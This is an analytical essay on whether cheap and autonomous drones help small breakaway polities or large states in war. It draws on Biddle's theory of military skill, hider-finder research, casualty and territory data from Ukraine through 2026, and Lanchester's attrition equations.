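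Sims fears that small groups will learn to do the same to water plants and power stations. People obey a state partly because it protects them, so a weak state that could not stop such attacks would lose its authority. It might keep its seat at the United Nations while somebody else ran much of its territory.

He suggests two candidates, a local warlord with AI-equipped drones and popular support, and a company backed by a great power. Sims models the second on the Hudson's Bay Company, a fur-trading firm to which Britain gave authority over vast territories in North America. For much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, it raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated with indigenous peoples there. In a modern version, data centres and automated drone factories would replace the fur traders and their forts. Sims mentions Yemen, where American air strikes have not defeated the Houthi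 movement, as a place where such a company might restore order.

The comparison weakens the hope that fragmentation will produce independent small polities. The Hudson's Bay Company ruled in the name of the British Empire, and in 1870 its territory passed to Canada. A drone company governing part of Yemen for a great power would likewise last only as long as its patron wanted.

Sims expects strong states across Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia to adapt by replacing much of their bureaucracy with AI, registering and tracking everyone inside their borders, and scanning communications for signs of discontent. He compares them to the Catholic Church, which lost much of Europe in the Reformation and became more centralised and better organised in what remained. He agrees with liberals who would call the result a technological police state, though he thinks people may accept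 it in exchange for order. In the New Books Network's summary of his argument, states become more powerful at home and more vulnerable to attack from outside.

If Sims is right, drones would help a region break away from a state that was already failing, but a similar region inside a strong state would never get started. His evidence for the first claim is weak, because states with excellent intelligence services carried out both of the June 2025 attacks, and by his own account Ukraine's did not change the fighting at the front. Sims presents the essay as a thought experiment and acknowledges that none of it may happen.

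### Why large states have lost to poorer opponents

Better weapons have often failed to save large states from defeat. Lyall and Wilson, in *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), found that states routinely beat insurgents in the nineteenth century but became steadily less likely to in the twentieth. They blame mechanisation, because soldiers who moved in vehicles had less contact with local people and learned less from them. Scholars still dispute this explanation, but if it is correct, replacing soldiers with drones could make the problem worse, since drones can watch people but can't ask their neighbours who they are. Those who expect large states to win need to show that cheap surveillance makes up for this lost information. Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined two centuries of such conflicts and concluded that the weak tend to win when they choose the opposite kind of strategy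 from the strong, whatever weapons each side has. On that evidence, a bigger drone fleet would not be enough unless the large state also chose the right strategy.

*Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) offers the explanation most favourable to the large-state view. France had held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about fifteen thousand, but after 1946 it sent nearly two hundred thousand troops and still lost to a guerrilla movement. Mack argued that such a war is total for the guerrillas but limited for the outside power, which they cannot invade. The outside power gives up when the war does too much harm at home. In Algeria, the French army crushed the rebels' network in the capital, but France still conceded independence within four years, mainly because of the harm the war was doing to France itself.

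Machines would reduce some of those burdens, which is a good reason to expect large states to persist in wars they used to abandon. But other burdens would remain. The French army's use of torture in Algiers also turned people in France against the war, and a massacre by drones could have the same effect.

Mack wrote about overseas powers that could withdraw. A central government fighting a breakaway region has more at stake, so the region can rely less on its opponent losing interest. Long-range drones may raise the stakes further. The guerrillas Mack studied could not threaten the survival of the countries they fought, which helped keep those wars limited. A region that can set fire to the capital's refineries may convince the larger state's citizens that they are fighting for survival too.

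## The case that weapons seldom settle the matter

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, has argued for more than twenty years that new weapons rarely change who wins. In his view, the side that uses its weapons better usually wins, and an army can't buy that ability along with the machines. His argument counts against both the view that drones will favour small polities and the view that they will favour large states.

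### Biddle's modern system

Shortly before the First World War, guns became so fast and accurate that soldiers who crossed open ground in the old way died in huge numbers. Armies responded by spreading out, taking cover, hiding from observers and advancing in small groups that could act without waiting for orders. While one group moved, others fired at the enemy to keep him under cover, a tactic called suppression. Infantry, tanks and artillery learned to fight together, which is called combined arms. Commanders also held troops in reserve and defended in depth, so that a breakthrough in one place did not bring down the whole front.

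Biddle named these methods the modern system in his book *Military Power* (2004). He argued that they protect soldiers even from the newest weapons and sensors, and that how well an army has mastered them is the main reason it wins or loses. On his account, a new weapon does heavy damage to an army that has not learned the system and much less to one that has. If he is right, people who watch a skilled army beat an unskilled one may credit the winner's weapons for a victory that was due to its skill.

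Heavy tank losses in Ukraine looked to many observers like proof of a revolution in warfare. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), Biddle replied that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, whereas Germany lost 113 percent of its starting number in 1943 alone. Few people called the tank obsolete then. Germany could lose more tanks in a year than it had owned at the start because its factories kept building them. A small polity's army would run out of tanks without such factories.

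Biddle made a similar calculation for artillery. He assumed that shells caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and, using Ukraine's count of those casualties, estimated about eight per hundred rounds fired. The figure was about two in the First World War and three in the Second, so he saw a slow, steady rise. He attributed the slow pace to the armies' ability to adapt. Russia had learned to jam the satellite signals that guided American rockets, for example, though he thought dispersal, cover and concealment mattered more. This was a reasonable test in August 2023, but drones have since overtaken shells as the main cause of casualties, so the test no longer covers the weapon in dispute.

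If Biddle is right, small polities have some reason for hope, because skill does not depend on population the way factory output does. But the modern system is hard to learn. Troops must carry out many tasks in a strict sequence under fire, and a breakaway region would probably have to train them during the war.

### Hiders and finders

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues extended Biddle's argument about fighting on land to the air in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article in the journal International Security. They argue that since the 1960s, better electronics and missiles have made the air so deadly that survival depends on finding the enemy while staying hidden.

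Aircraft stand out against the sky and cannot take much damage. Air defences on the ground can hide better, but a radar gives away its position when it searches. Each side therefore tries to deceive, blind or destroy the other's sensors while protecting its own. Drones face the same competition, and against good air defences they need help from jammers, decoys, intelligence and trained crews. Strong states have more of all of these.

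Calcara and colleagues therefore expected the stronger side in a war to use drones more and gain more from them. They tested this against the opposite idea, that drones reduce the stronger side's advantage. If that were true, weaker sides should turn to drones, especially when close to defeat.

In Libya in 2019, the UN-recognised government in Tripoli was weaker than the forces of General Khalifa Haftar. Turkey gave it twelve TB2 drones between May and July. Haftar's forces, which had Russian-made air defences from the United Arab Emirates, destroyed nearly all of them within months. The government's drones became effective only after Turkey also sent air-defence missiles, jamming equipment and trained personnel. By mid-2020 the government had lost 22 of its 24 drones but still held Tripoli. Foreigners had made, supplied and operated all the drones on both sides.

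In Syria, the Islamic State and other rebels flew small drones, with little effect on the fighting. Turkey's larger drones badly hurt the Syrian army around Idlib in early 2020, but Turkey abruptly lost its advantage when Syrian troops stopped using mobile phones and sent messages on paper. The Syrian government, the Kurds, the Islamic State and other rebel groups each came close to collapse at some point in the war, and none of them turned to military drones in response. In Nagorno-Karabakh, the drones that mattered belonged to Azerbaijan, which spent more than three times as much on defence as Armenia.

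Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones had widened the gap between strong and weak. Libya fits this less neatly than the other two wars, because the weaker side there used drones and survived. They would answer, fairly, that Turkey saved it, but a small polity with the right patron might not care whether the drones or the patron saved it.

Calcara and colleagues' finding that drones gave attackers no general advantage does not count against the case for small polities either. They were mostly refuting the claim that drones would slip through air defences and make attacking easier, whereas Hammes argues that new weapons make attacking harder.

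### What the theory leaves out

Calcara and colleagues studied mainly MALE drones, which they classify as weighing more than 600 kilograms. They mentioned the small commercial drones that armed groups flew in Syria, but judged them fit only for ambushes and terror-like attacks. They wrote before armies used FPV drones in large numbers. An FPV drone does not have to survive its mission, so a theory about how expensive aircraft survive applies much less to it. Long-range air defences also struggle to find such small, low-flying drones. We can also conclude little from the failure of desperate rebels to acquire drones that cost millions of dollars.

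The theory held up well for larger drones in Ukraine. Four of the five original collaborators returned to the subject that July in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022). Ukraine's TB2s had helped to stop Russian columns in the first days of the invasion, but a Ukrainian pilot said they were "almost useless" once Russia had organised its air defences.

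In the same article, Calcara and colleagues saw some truth in the idea that cheap, expendable drones would help weaker actors, but pointed out that a drone good enough to get through defended airspace costs more and is therefore less expendable. They also noted that defenders have cheap ways to bring drones down, and that artificial intelligence helps defenders as well as attackers. Russia's Molniya partly supports the first point, since better equipment made it many times more expensive, though still far cheaper than a Lancet.

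Layton Mandle of the US Army War College applied the hider-finder argument to small drones in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*. According to Mandle, most FPV strikes on armoured vehicles hit vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped, and FPV drones accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the vehicles destroyed. Mandle also cited a forecast that Russia's greater numbers would bring it a costly victory through peace talks in 2025. The war was still going on in December 2026, so Russia's size had not decided it as quickly as the forecast implied.

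### Bad armies and good drones

Salinas and LeVay, two American military instructors, described drones in 2025 as the forefront of a military revolution but have since changed their minds. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (2026), they compare drones to the mounted knights of medieval Europe. They argue that knights dominated because the Roman state was no longer there to pay and drill disciplined infantry, and horsemen could easily ride down frightened men who broke ranks. Infantry recovered when the Swiss cantons trained dense blocks of pikemen, who fought much like the ancient Macedonians.

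Salinas and LeVay think drones flourish in Ukraine for a similar reason. Russia failed to coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft in 2022 and settled into fixed positions, where drones find easy targets. They argue that an army that kept moving and controlled the air would drive out the drone crews and reduce drones to a deadly nuisance.

Nobody has yet seen such an army do this. In the 2025 exercise, ten Ukrainian drone operators neutralised two NATO battalions. The battalions were new to drones, but they came from armies that value the kind of manoeuvre Salinas and LeVay admire. Salinas and LeVay concede that endurance may matter more than elegance, and that they may have judged Russia too much by Western ideas of how to fight.

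Salinas and LeVay also make an exception for guerrilla war. Fighters can hide disassembled drones in a city or the countryside, reassemble them and harass an occupying army cheaply for years. Salinas and LeVay think drones used this way threaten the occupier's patience more than its army. This is a large exception for small polities, since many could win only by exhausting an occupier. The Swiss example should also encourage them, because the cantons were small polities that beat richer enemies by training better infantry.

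### Which war, which aim, which drone

Two scholars, one at Cornell University and the other at a US Air Force school, have tried to reconcile those who believe drones decide wars with those who doubt it. They think the answer depends on the type of war, what each side wants and which drones each side has.

They distinguish conventional wars between states, civil wars, and interventions, in which an outside state joins another country's civil war. The aim may be to overthrow a government, take territory or change a policy. Two states fighting over territory or survival tend to commit everything they have, so a single type of weapon makes less difference. In a civil war, the two sides often have fewer kinds of weapon, so each matters more. An intervening state can withdraw, like the overseas powers Mack wrote about, so an opponent that keeps hurting it cheaply may persuade it to leave.

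The scholars therefore expect drones to matter more in civil wars and interventions than in conventional wars. They conclude that drones have changed the fighting in Ukraine but will not decide the outcome of the war, while Houthi drones helped push Saudi Arabia into a truce. They also think drones from the UAE, Turkey and Iran saved Ethiopia's government in 2021, when rebels from the Tigray region were approaching the capital.

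A larger effect does not necessarily help the smaller side. In Ethiopia, the government had armed drones and the rebels had none. The scholars' scheme also gives no clear answer for the imagined region of two million. Its war of secession would be a civil war, which suggests that drones would matter a lot, but also a war over territory, which suggests they would matter less. One case of each type of war is too few to show which consideration should weigh more. The prediction is clearer and less encouraging for a small country invaded by its neighbour, because that would be a conventional war over territory or survival.

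### Wars that last longer

In *The democratisation and diversification of war*, a British Academy paper, Berdal (2026) finds little evidence that new technology is making wars more decisive. If anything, he concludes, wars in some parts of the world are lasting longer and settling less. He attributes this partly to technology and partly to governments, which he thinks now feel less bound by the old restraints on using force.

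A small polity mostly needs to avoid defeat, so an indecisive war may be enough for it. A rebel government that still runs its territory after ten years of stalemate has held out, even if its people are poorer and no other country has recognised it. Sceptics usually ask whether drones bring victory, but drones could help such a polity a great deal without deciding the war. The people who live there would still suffer badly.

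### The reply from scale

People who disagree with Biddle now point mainly to the number of drones in use. In 2019 a UN envoy called Libya the largest drone war in the world, when observers had recorded about 1,040 strikes there in eight months. In September 2025 alone, Russia launched roughly twice that many drones of a single model, the Molniya-2. Michael Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine* podcast that the use of drones by the million is "fundamentally transforming the way that countries fight".

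Numbers on this scale could create a problem that Biddle's loss rates do not capture. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a US Army War College article, discusses a question the researcher Jack Watling raised about how an army in Nagorno-Karabakh could reach its enemy with enough strength left to fight. The modern system requires soldiers to spread out to survive and to concentrate to break through. If drones are cheap enough to hunt individual soldiers, an army may have to spread out too thinly to concentrate. Dispersal would still save lives, as Biddle says, but conquest would become much harder.

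Skill would still matter in such a war. The RUSI analyst attributed Ukraine's improvement to better cooperation between combat arms more than to drones, which is close to what Biddle would have predicted. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, also emphasizes doctrine, though he thinks Ukraine is changing it for everyone.

Both camps cite the Dutch, who fought the much larger Spanish empire more than four centuries ago. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is leading a military revolution but needs more Western support* describes how the Dutch gained capabilities that only great powers had possessed, without inventing fundamentally new weapons, and argues that Ukraine is doing the same with long-range strikes. Salinas and LeVay cite Dutch battalions to show that firearms changed war slowly, since armies needed centuries of experiment and reorganisation after the first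 handguns appeared. These readings are compatible, because a small state may be able to match a great power for a while if it reorganises first.

Mandle accepts that full autonomy could overturn the sceptical argument and, much like Ferguson, expects that only states with drone swarms of their own could resist a swarm. The Pentagon requires its weapons to leave room for human judgment over the use of force, and Mandle thinks that hostile states or armed groups, unable to challenge great powers in other ways, may adopt full autonomy before those powers do.

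## Do cheap drones favour the side that holds ground? The evidence from Ukraine

Russia attacked in Ukraine throughout 2025 and took less than one percent of the country. It kept attacking in 2026, suffered its heaviest losses of the war that autumn, and held less land at the end of some months than at the start. Drones caused most of those losses, so Ukraine looks like the best evidence that cheap drones help whoever holds ground, although both armies have also attacked with drones, and mines, artillery, shortages of men and Western help have shaped the fighting.

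### Why a massed attack fails

Attackers usually break a defended line by gathering far more men and vehicles at one point than the defender has there, then sending reserves through the gap before the defender can close it. Drones make each of these steps harder.

Forces gathering for an attack are difficult to hide. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, reports that drones supply 86 percent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front every day, reports in *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) that neither army has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometres of the front in the numbers a breakthrough needs.

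The troops then have to cross the kill zone. In May 2026 ISW said it extended 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line and was still expanding. It grows as drones fly further. One Ukrainian operator told Molloy that an off-the-shelf quadcopter has a range of 3 kilometres, but his unit's modified ones can fly 15 kilometres out and back.

Covering 20 kilometres takes about five hours on foot, or forty minutes in a vehicle at 30 kilometres an hour. Drone crews can hunt vehicles and even single soldiers during that time, because a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*.

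Armies respond to drones by spreading out, but then too few soldiers reach the enemy's line. Since 2025 Russia has attacked mainly with groups of one to three soldiers on foot. If they take a trench, their food, ammunition and reinforcements have to cross the same ground behind them. An army gains little from a gap in the enemy's line if it can't send a large force through.

The defender has to spread out as well. Ukraine holds its positions so thinly that Russian soldiers slip between them, and in many places Russian and Ukrainian positions are scattered and mixed together, with no continuous line.

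Fog offers a rough test of how much drones help the side that holds ground. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Brief Overview of Frontline Changes in November 2025* (2025) describes Russian assaults under cover of thick fog that repeatedly cut visibility to 20 or 30 metres. Russia's gains that month were its largest in a year. The fog also helped Ukraine relieve and resupply exposed units, and Russia had other advantages at the time, so the fog does not explain the whole advance. But Russian commanders evidently preferred to attack when drones could not see.

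### The price of a square kilometre

Estimates for the start of the war put drones' share of casualties under 10 percent, and Biddle still assumed in August 2023 that shells caused 85 percent of Russian casualties. By 2026 The Kyiv Independent and Molloy both put the drones' share at around 80 percent. That may be somewhat high, because Ukrainian counts draw on drone video, according to h.ua's *У листопаді 2026 року Росія втратила рекордні 68 104 військових* (2026), which is more likely to capture drone hits than casualties from mines.

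Russia's advance at first sped up as drones spread, although it should have slowed if drones simply favoured the defender. Ukraine's drone use rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, by Molloy's figures. Russia took about 0.6 percent of Ukraine in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, or roughly 10 and 13 square kilometres a day, according to Particle.news' *New CSIS Report Finds Russia’s Ukraine Advance Crawling*. Russia was building up its own drone force over the same period.

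The slowdown came in 2026, and the cost of each square kilometre rose steeply with it.

| Period | Russian gain per day | Russian casualties per km² gained | Who measured the land | Who counted the casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–November 2024 | 26 km² | 53 | ISW | ISW, whose figure for November matches Ukraine's |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 km² | below about 93 | ISW | Ukraine's General Staff |
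| January to early December 2026 | about 5 km² | about 260 | Ukraine's army chief | Ukraine's General Staff |
| November 2026 alone | under 0.7 km² | more than 3,400 | ISW | Ukraine's General Staff |

The first row comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 5, 2024* (2024), which gives about 125,800 casualties for 2,356 square kilometres. Only an upper limit is available for 2025. h.ua reports that the General Staff counted 449,404 Russian casualties in the first eleven months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year, so the 2025 total must have been lower.

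The land figure for 2026 comes from Mykhailo Drapatyi, who commands Ukraine's armed forces. *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) compares his figure with the 6,500 square kilometres that Russia claims. Both governments have an interest in the answer, but Drapatyi's figure is higher than ISW's, which suggests he was not trying to make Russia's gains look as small as possible. He may have counted the land Russia took without subtracting what Ukraine won back.

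Ukraine's figures for Russian casualties deserve more suspicion. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) points out that they do not show how many of the soldiers died, and Ukraine benefits from reporting high numbers. Western governments reportedly reached a similar estimate for November, nearly 70,000 killed and seriously wounded. But even if Ukraine reported honestly in 2024 and doubled the true figure in 2026, Russian casualties per square kilometre taken would still have been about two and a half times as high in 2026 as in 2024.

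The last row of the table shows why this ratio should be used cautiously. ISW's net gain for November was tiny because Ukraine retook almost as much land as it lost. Russian forces took or consolidated 196 square kilometres that month, at about 350 casualties per square kilometre. The ratio is meaningless when Russia loses ground overall.

It also leaves out the defenders' casualties. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, Dec. 3, 2025* (2025) lists 400,000 Ukrainians killed or injured, compared with more than 790,000 Russians by an American general's estimate from April 2025.

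### From slow advance to net loss

Russia advanced 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 in the same months of 2025, by ISW's count. In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine regained more land than it lost for the first time since its failed 2023 counteroffensive.

April was the first full month in which ISW recorded a net Russian loss, of 116 square kilometres. DeepState, a Ukrainian monitoring group, recorded a Russian gain of 141 square kilometres that month. Bias is an unlikely explanation, because the Ukrainian group's figure is more favourable to Russia. The two groups more probably differ in how they count areas where both sides have soldiers but neither has control.

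Russia lost ground again in September and October. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which republishes ISW's work, reports that Russia took 139.85 square kilometres in October and lost 167.14. Ukraine counted 54,400 Russian casualties that month, a record until it counted 68,104 in November.

Monitors disagree about whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. ISW recorded a net Russian gain of under 20 square kilometres, according to Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*. Black Bird Group, a non-governmental organisation that tracks the Russian military, found a net Russian loss of 88 square kilometres that month and 257 over three months, according to Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*. The difference between the two November figures is small for a front more than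 1,000 kilometres long, equivalent to a strip about 100 metres wide along it.

Saillofest puts Russia's net loss from March to November at about 300 square kilometres. But ISW shows a net Russian gain for the year as a whole, so Russia must have made all its net gains in January and February.

Ukraine has not turned the war around either. Using Ukrainian military data, Jomini of the West (2026) found in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that Russia had a sixth straight weekly loss at the end of November. But that loss was the smallest of the six, Ukraine gained nothing that week, and Russia took 14 square kilometres near Kharkiv. The ground was also beginning to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move.

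Drones have made it hard for Russia to take more land, and they also seem to have made it hard for Ukraine to recover what it has lost. At the end of 2025 Russia held about 19.3 percent of Ukraine (about 116,000 square kilometres), including the land it had seized before 2022. At the pace Black Bird Group measured this autumn, Ukraine would need more than a century to recover it.

### Drones on the attack

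Russia responded to the kill zone with infiltration. Small groups of soldiers hide in cellars, tree lines and ruins, work their way past Ukrainian positions and gather behind them until there are enough men to attack. The method depends on the defenders being spread thin, which is partly a result of drones. By late 2026 it was working less well. In *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026), an Al Jazeera report republished by Dominican Republic Post, retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets said that Ukraine had become better at finding infiltrators and that Russia had fewer men to send. More than a third of the land Russia captured in November was in areas where its soldiers had already been for months.

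Russia also built an elite drone unit, Rubicon, to attack the support that defenders rely on. From early 2025, first in Russia's Kursk region, its crews attacked supply vehicles well behind the front and hunted Ukrainian drone operators. With little food or ammunition reaching them, the soldiers at the front weakened until Russian infantry could push them out. ISW credits this approach with the fall of Pokrovsk, a city in eastern Ukraine, after a 22-month campaign.

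Russia took Pokrovsk slowly. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025) found that after 118 days of fighting inside the city, which covers about 30 square kilometres, Russia had consolidated its hold on two thirds of it. Capturing the city did not open the way to further advances.

Rubicon then weakened. Ukraine had been killing the unit's operators since at least August 2025, and Russia lowered the unit's entry standards to expand it. A Ukrainian drone operator told The Kyiv Independent that a Russian drive to recruit students as pilots reached only 16 percent of its target in four months.

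Ukraine used similar methods in 2026 and took them further. It first destroyed air defences and radars, which let its drones fly deeper. In May it was hitting trucks on highways more than 100 kilometres behind the front, and Russian officials and bloggers reported attacks at 160 kilometres. Its main weapon on those roads was the Hornet, an American-made one-way attack drone that costs about $5,000. The same Ukrainian operator said that Russian depots once 60 to 80 kilometres behind the front had moved back to 100 or 120 kilometres, and that some had returned to Russia.

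Armoured vehicles then began attacking again. In March Ukrainian vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions in the south, something ISW considered impossible in 2025. Ukrainian crews had cleared the way by attacking Russian drone launch sites and shooting drones down. According to a Russian military blogger, Ukraine had sent 300 to 400 drones at once into one small sector during its February attacks there.

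This looks a lot like suppression in Biddle's modern system, except that the attacker now suppresses drone crews. If so, drones favour the defender only while the defender's own drones are flying, and the attacker has to ground them in one place for long enough to get through.

Later operations had some success. Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi, near the town of Lyman, stopped Russia from surrounding a belt of fortified cities, according to *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026). h.ua credits another Ukrainian operation with retaking 875 square kilometres. That took ten months, or about 3 square kilometres a day, roughly the pace of Russia's failing offensive in the spring. Neither army has managed to move large forces deep into the enemy's rear, which ISW calls operational manoeuvre.

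Raids are different from attempts to take and hold ground. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft in Operation Spider Web in June 2025, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed 10. Even the lower figure is a lot of damage for a hundred or so small drones. But the drones did not have to cross a kill zone, because trucks had carried them, hidden, along ordinary Russian roads, and Ukraine did not try to hold anything it hit.

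Similarly, seven Ukrainian naval drones launched from a larger vessel sank a Russian corvette near the Libyan port of Benghazi on 22 November 2026, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026). Ukraine's drones have also cut Russian oil production, by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April according to a Reuters estimate cited by the Kyiv Independent. Russia's oil revenue still rose that year because the war in Iran had pushed up prices.

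Russia can do the same to Ukraine, and on a larger scale. On 1 December it struck the bridges over the Dnipro in Kyiv with drones and missiles, and for several hours people could not cross between the two halves of the capital. Ukraine's front line was holding well at the time, but that did not protect the bridges.

### Mines, shells, men and Western help

The front became static before drones dominated it. ISW dates the positional phase of the war, in which neither side could make large advances, from late 2023. Drones were causing far fewer casualties then than they do now, and minefields and artillery had already stopped Ukraine's counteroffensive that summer. Mines, shells and trenches can evidently produce a stalemate even when drones contribute much less.

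Drones have since taken over part of artillery's work. According to Molloy, FPV drones became central to Ukraine's war effort especially because it was short of shells. So drones' share of casualties rose partly because Ukraine was firing fewer shells, and the 80 percent figure doesn't mean the front became five times as deadly. Molloy also credits drones with 60 to 70 percent of Russian equipment losses, far above Mandle's 10 to 15 percent. Mandle counted only vehicles destroyed by FPV drones, while Molloy includes damaged equipment and all tactical drones. Neither figure shows how many of those vehicles a mine had stopped first.

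The effect of manpower is harder to separate from that of drones, because drones are a large part of the reason Russia is short of soldiers. Russia's monthly casualties have reportedly exceeded its recruitment since December 2025. Smart and Pfarrer (2026), in *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, cite an estimate by the economist Janis Kluge of about 29,000 new contracts a month, less than half of November's reported losses. Some of the wounded will return, but a method of attack that uses up infantry needs a surplus of soldiers.

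Russia could get more men by conscripting them, but its government has so far preferred not to. In an October survey, 57 percent of Russians said they feared a general mobilisation. Part of Ukraine's success therefore comes from a political choice in Moscow that the current government or a later one could reverse.

Bad orders add to Russian losses. In *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026), the Ukrainian corps fighting near Dobropillia says that Russian commanders had deadlines for taking towns during peace talks and could not call off failing attacks. The corps is not a neutral source, but its explanation fits a month in which casualties rose but gains did not.

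Western help probably mattered a great deal in 2026. On 1 February SpaceX cut off Russian troops from Starlink, the satellite internet service that both armies used to control drones and pass orders. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute called the cutoff game changing. ISW is more cautious, because Ukraine had prepared its counterattack for months and began it by 29 January at the latest. It also credits software that combines drone video with other sensor data, and better planning by Ukrainian staffs. ISW is not neutral, since it urges Ukraine's partners to expand their support, but here it plays down the foreign contribution.

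Drones were everywhere in both 2025 and 2026, but which side had the better drone force changed. In 2025 Russia had closed most of the gap, and it advanced 13 square kilometres a day. In April 2026 a Ukrainian official put Ukraine's lead in strike drones at 1.3 to 1. By then Rubicon was weaker, Russia had lost Starlink, and its advance had stopped. Drones seem to slow advances by either side, and which side advances depends on who is winning the drone war and who has infantry left.

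### How much of the fighting is autonomous

Most of these drones had human pilots. Neither army publishes how many of its strikes software completes, but their behaviour suggests that both still rely on pilots. Both hunt drone crews, which would achieve little if the drones could fight without them. Russia suffered badly when it lost its satellite link. It also bought large numbers of FPV drones that pilots steer through a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. A 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, seven times the price of a basic radio-controlled drone. An army would have much less reason to pay that if its software could reliably complete strikes without a pilot.

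Software does help guide many drones over the last stretch of their flight. The Hornet can engage targets semi-autonomously, and Russian bloggers said its artificial intelligence and Starlink connection were why Russian forces could not jam it. In May they feared that Ukraine could fully automate it within six to twelve months. Drones that choose their own targets already exist, as the case of the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia showed, but the New York Times found in August that neither army was using machine vision at scale for anything beyond final guidance.

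The evidence from Ukraine comes mostly from cheap, remotely piloted drones, so using it to predict the effects of autonomous weapons is extrapolation. Autonomy could help either the defender or the attacker. Ukraine got its armour forward partly by attacking Russian drone crews, and that tactic would work less well against a defence with no crews near the front. But an attacker who no longer needed pilots could send many more drones at once.

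### What Ukraine cannot show

Ukraine is large enough to withstand slow losses of ground. On the main fronts Russia advanced 15 to 70 metres a day, according to Particle.news' summary of CSIS's work. An army advancing at that rate would cross a polity 50 kilometres deep in about two to nine years.

Depth matters even more for targets behind the front. Russia moved its depots to 100 kilometres or more behind the front after Ukrainian drones reached them. A polity 50 kilometres deep could not move its depots that far back, and enemy drones with the Hornet's range could reach its capital, its workshops and its only power station from the first day.

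Ukraine also survived long enough to build a dense screen of drones. Russia took most of the land it has gained since 2022 in the first weeks of the invasion, before that screen was there to stop it. A small polity would need its drones and trained crews before the war began.

Ukraine also depends on outside help that a breakaway region would be unlikely to get. As a recognised state, it can sign defence agreements and buy weapons openly. Its 2027 budget depends on a European Union loan that member governments had still not approved at the end of November. It relies on an American company for the satellite link that Russia lost, and November's trouble with Starshield showed that Ukraine's own access is not guaranteed.

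A smaller polity does not suffer fewer casualties, either. The 400,000 Ukrainians killed or injured by the end of 2025 would equal a fifth of the imagined region's two million people.

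## Does the advantage survive a difference in size? The arithmetic of attrition

A small polity can win most of its fights and still run out of machines before its enemy does. How much better it has to fight to avoid this depends on how much larger the enemy is and on how being outnumbered affects losses. Engineers and naval officers wrote simple equations for this more than a century ago. The equations leave out terrain, morale and surprise, so they can't forecast a war, but they show how large a disadvantage being small can be.

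### The linear law and the square law

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out the best-known version of the arithmetic of attrition during the First World War. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) recounts that an American naval lieutenant, J. V. Chase, had reached the same result for gunfire in 1902, in a paper that stayed classified until 1972.

Suppose a state sends 4,000 machines against a polity's 1,000, and that all the machines are equally good.

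Lanchester's linear law describes two scattered forces that have to search for each other. The state's extra machines find more targets, but they also give the polity more targets to find, so both sides lose machines at the same rate. When the polity has lost all 1,000 of its machines, the state has also lost 1,000 and has 3,000 left. To fight the state to a draw, the polity would have to destroy four machines for each one it lost.

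The square law describes a fight in the open, where every machine can shoot at every enemy and switches targets as soon as one is out of action. The state now fires four times as many shots at a force a quarter of the size, so the polity loses sixteen times as large a share of its force in the same time. If R and G are the numbers on each side and r and g are how effective each machine is, the quantity rR² − gG² stays the same throughout the battle. The state therefore wipes out the polity's force and finishes with the square root of 4,000² − 1,000², or about 3,870 machines, having lost only 130. To match the state, each of the polity's machines would have to be sixteen times as effective.

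A third model suits Hammes's picture of a defender who hides while the attacker moves. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (Slavík and Švigler, 2026) describes it alongside the other two. The hidden side aims its fire, while the exposed side fires into an area and hits less as its targets thin out. Suppose each hidden defender destroys one attacker every ten days, and 4,000 attackers firing blind destroy 4 percent of the defenders a day. Then 800 defenders can fight the 4,000 attackers to a draw. In the open, each defender would have to be 25 times as effective as each attacker to do the same. Here each starts out 12.5 times as effective, and the gap widens as the surviving defenders become harder to find.

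Hiding doesn't remove the disadvantage of being small. If the state doubles its force to 8,000, the polity needs 3,200 defenders, four times as many as before. Hiding also stops helping if the attackers can see where to aim, and cheap drones with cameras are very good at finding people who are hiding.

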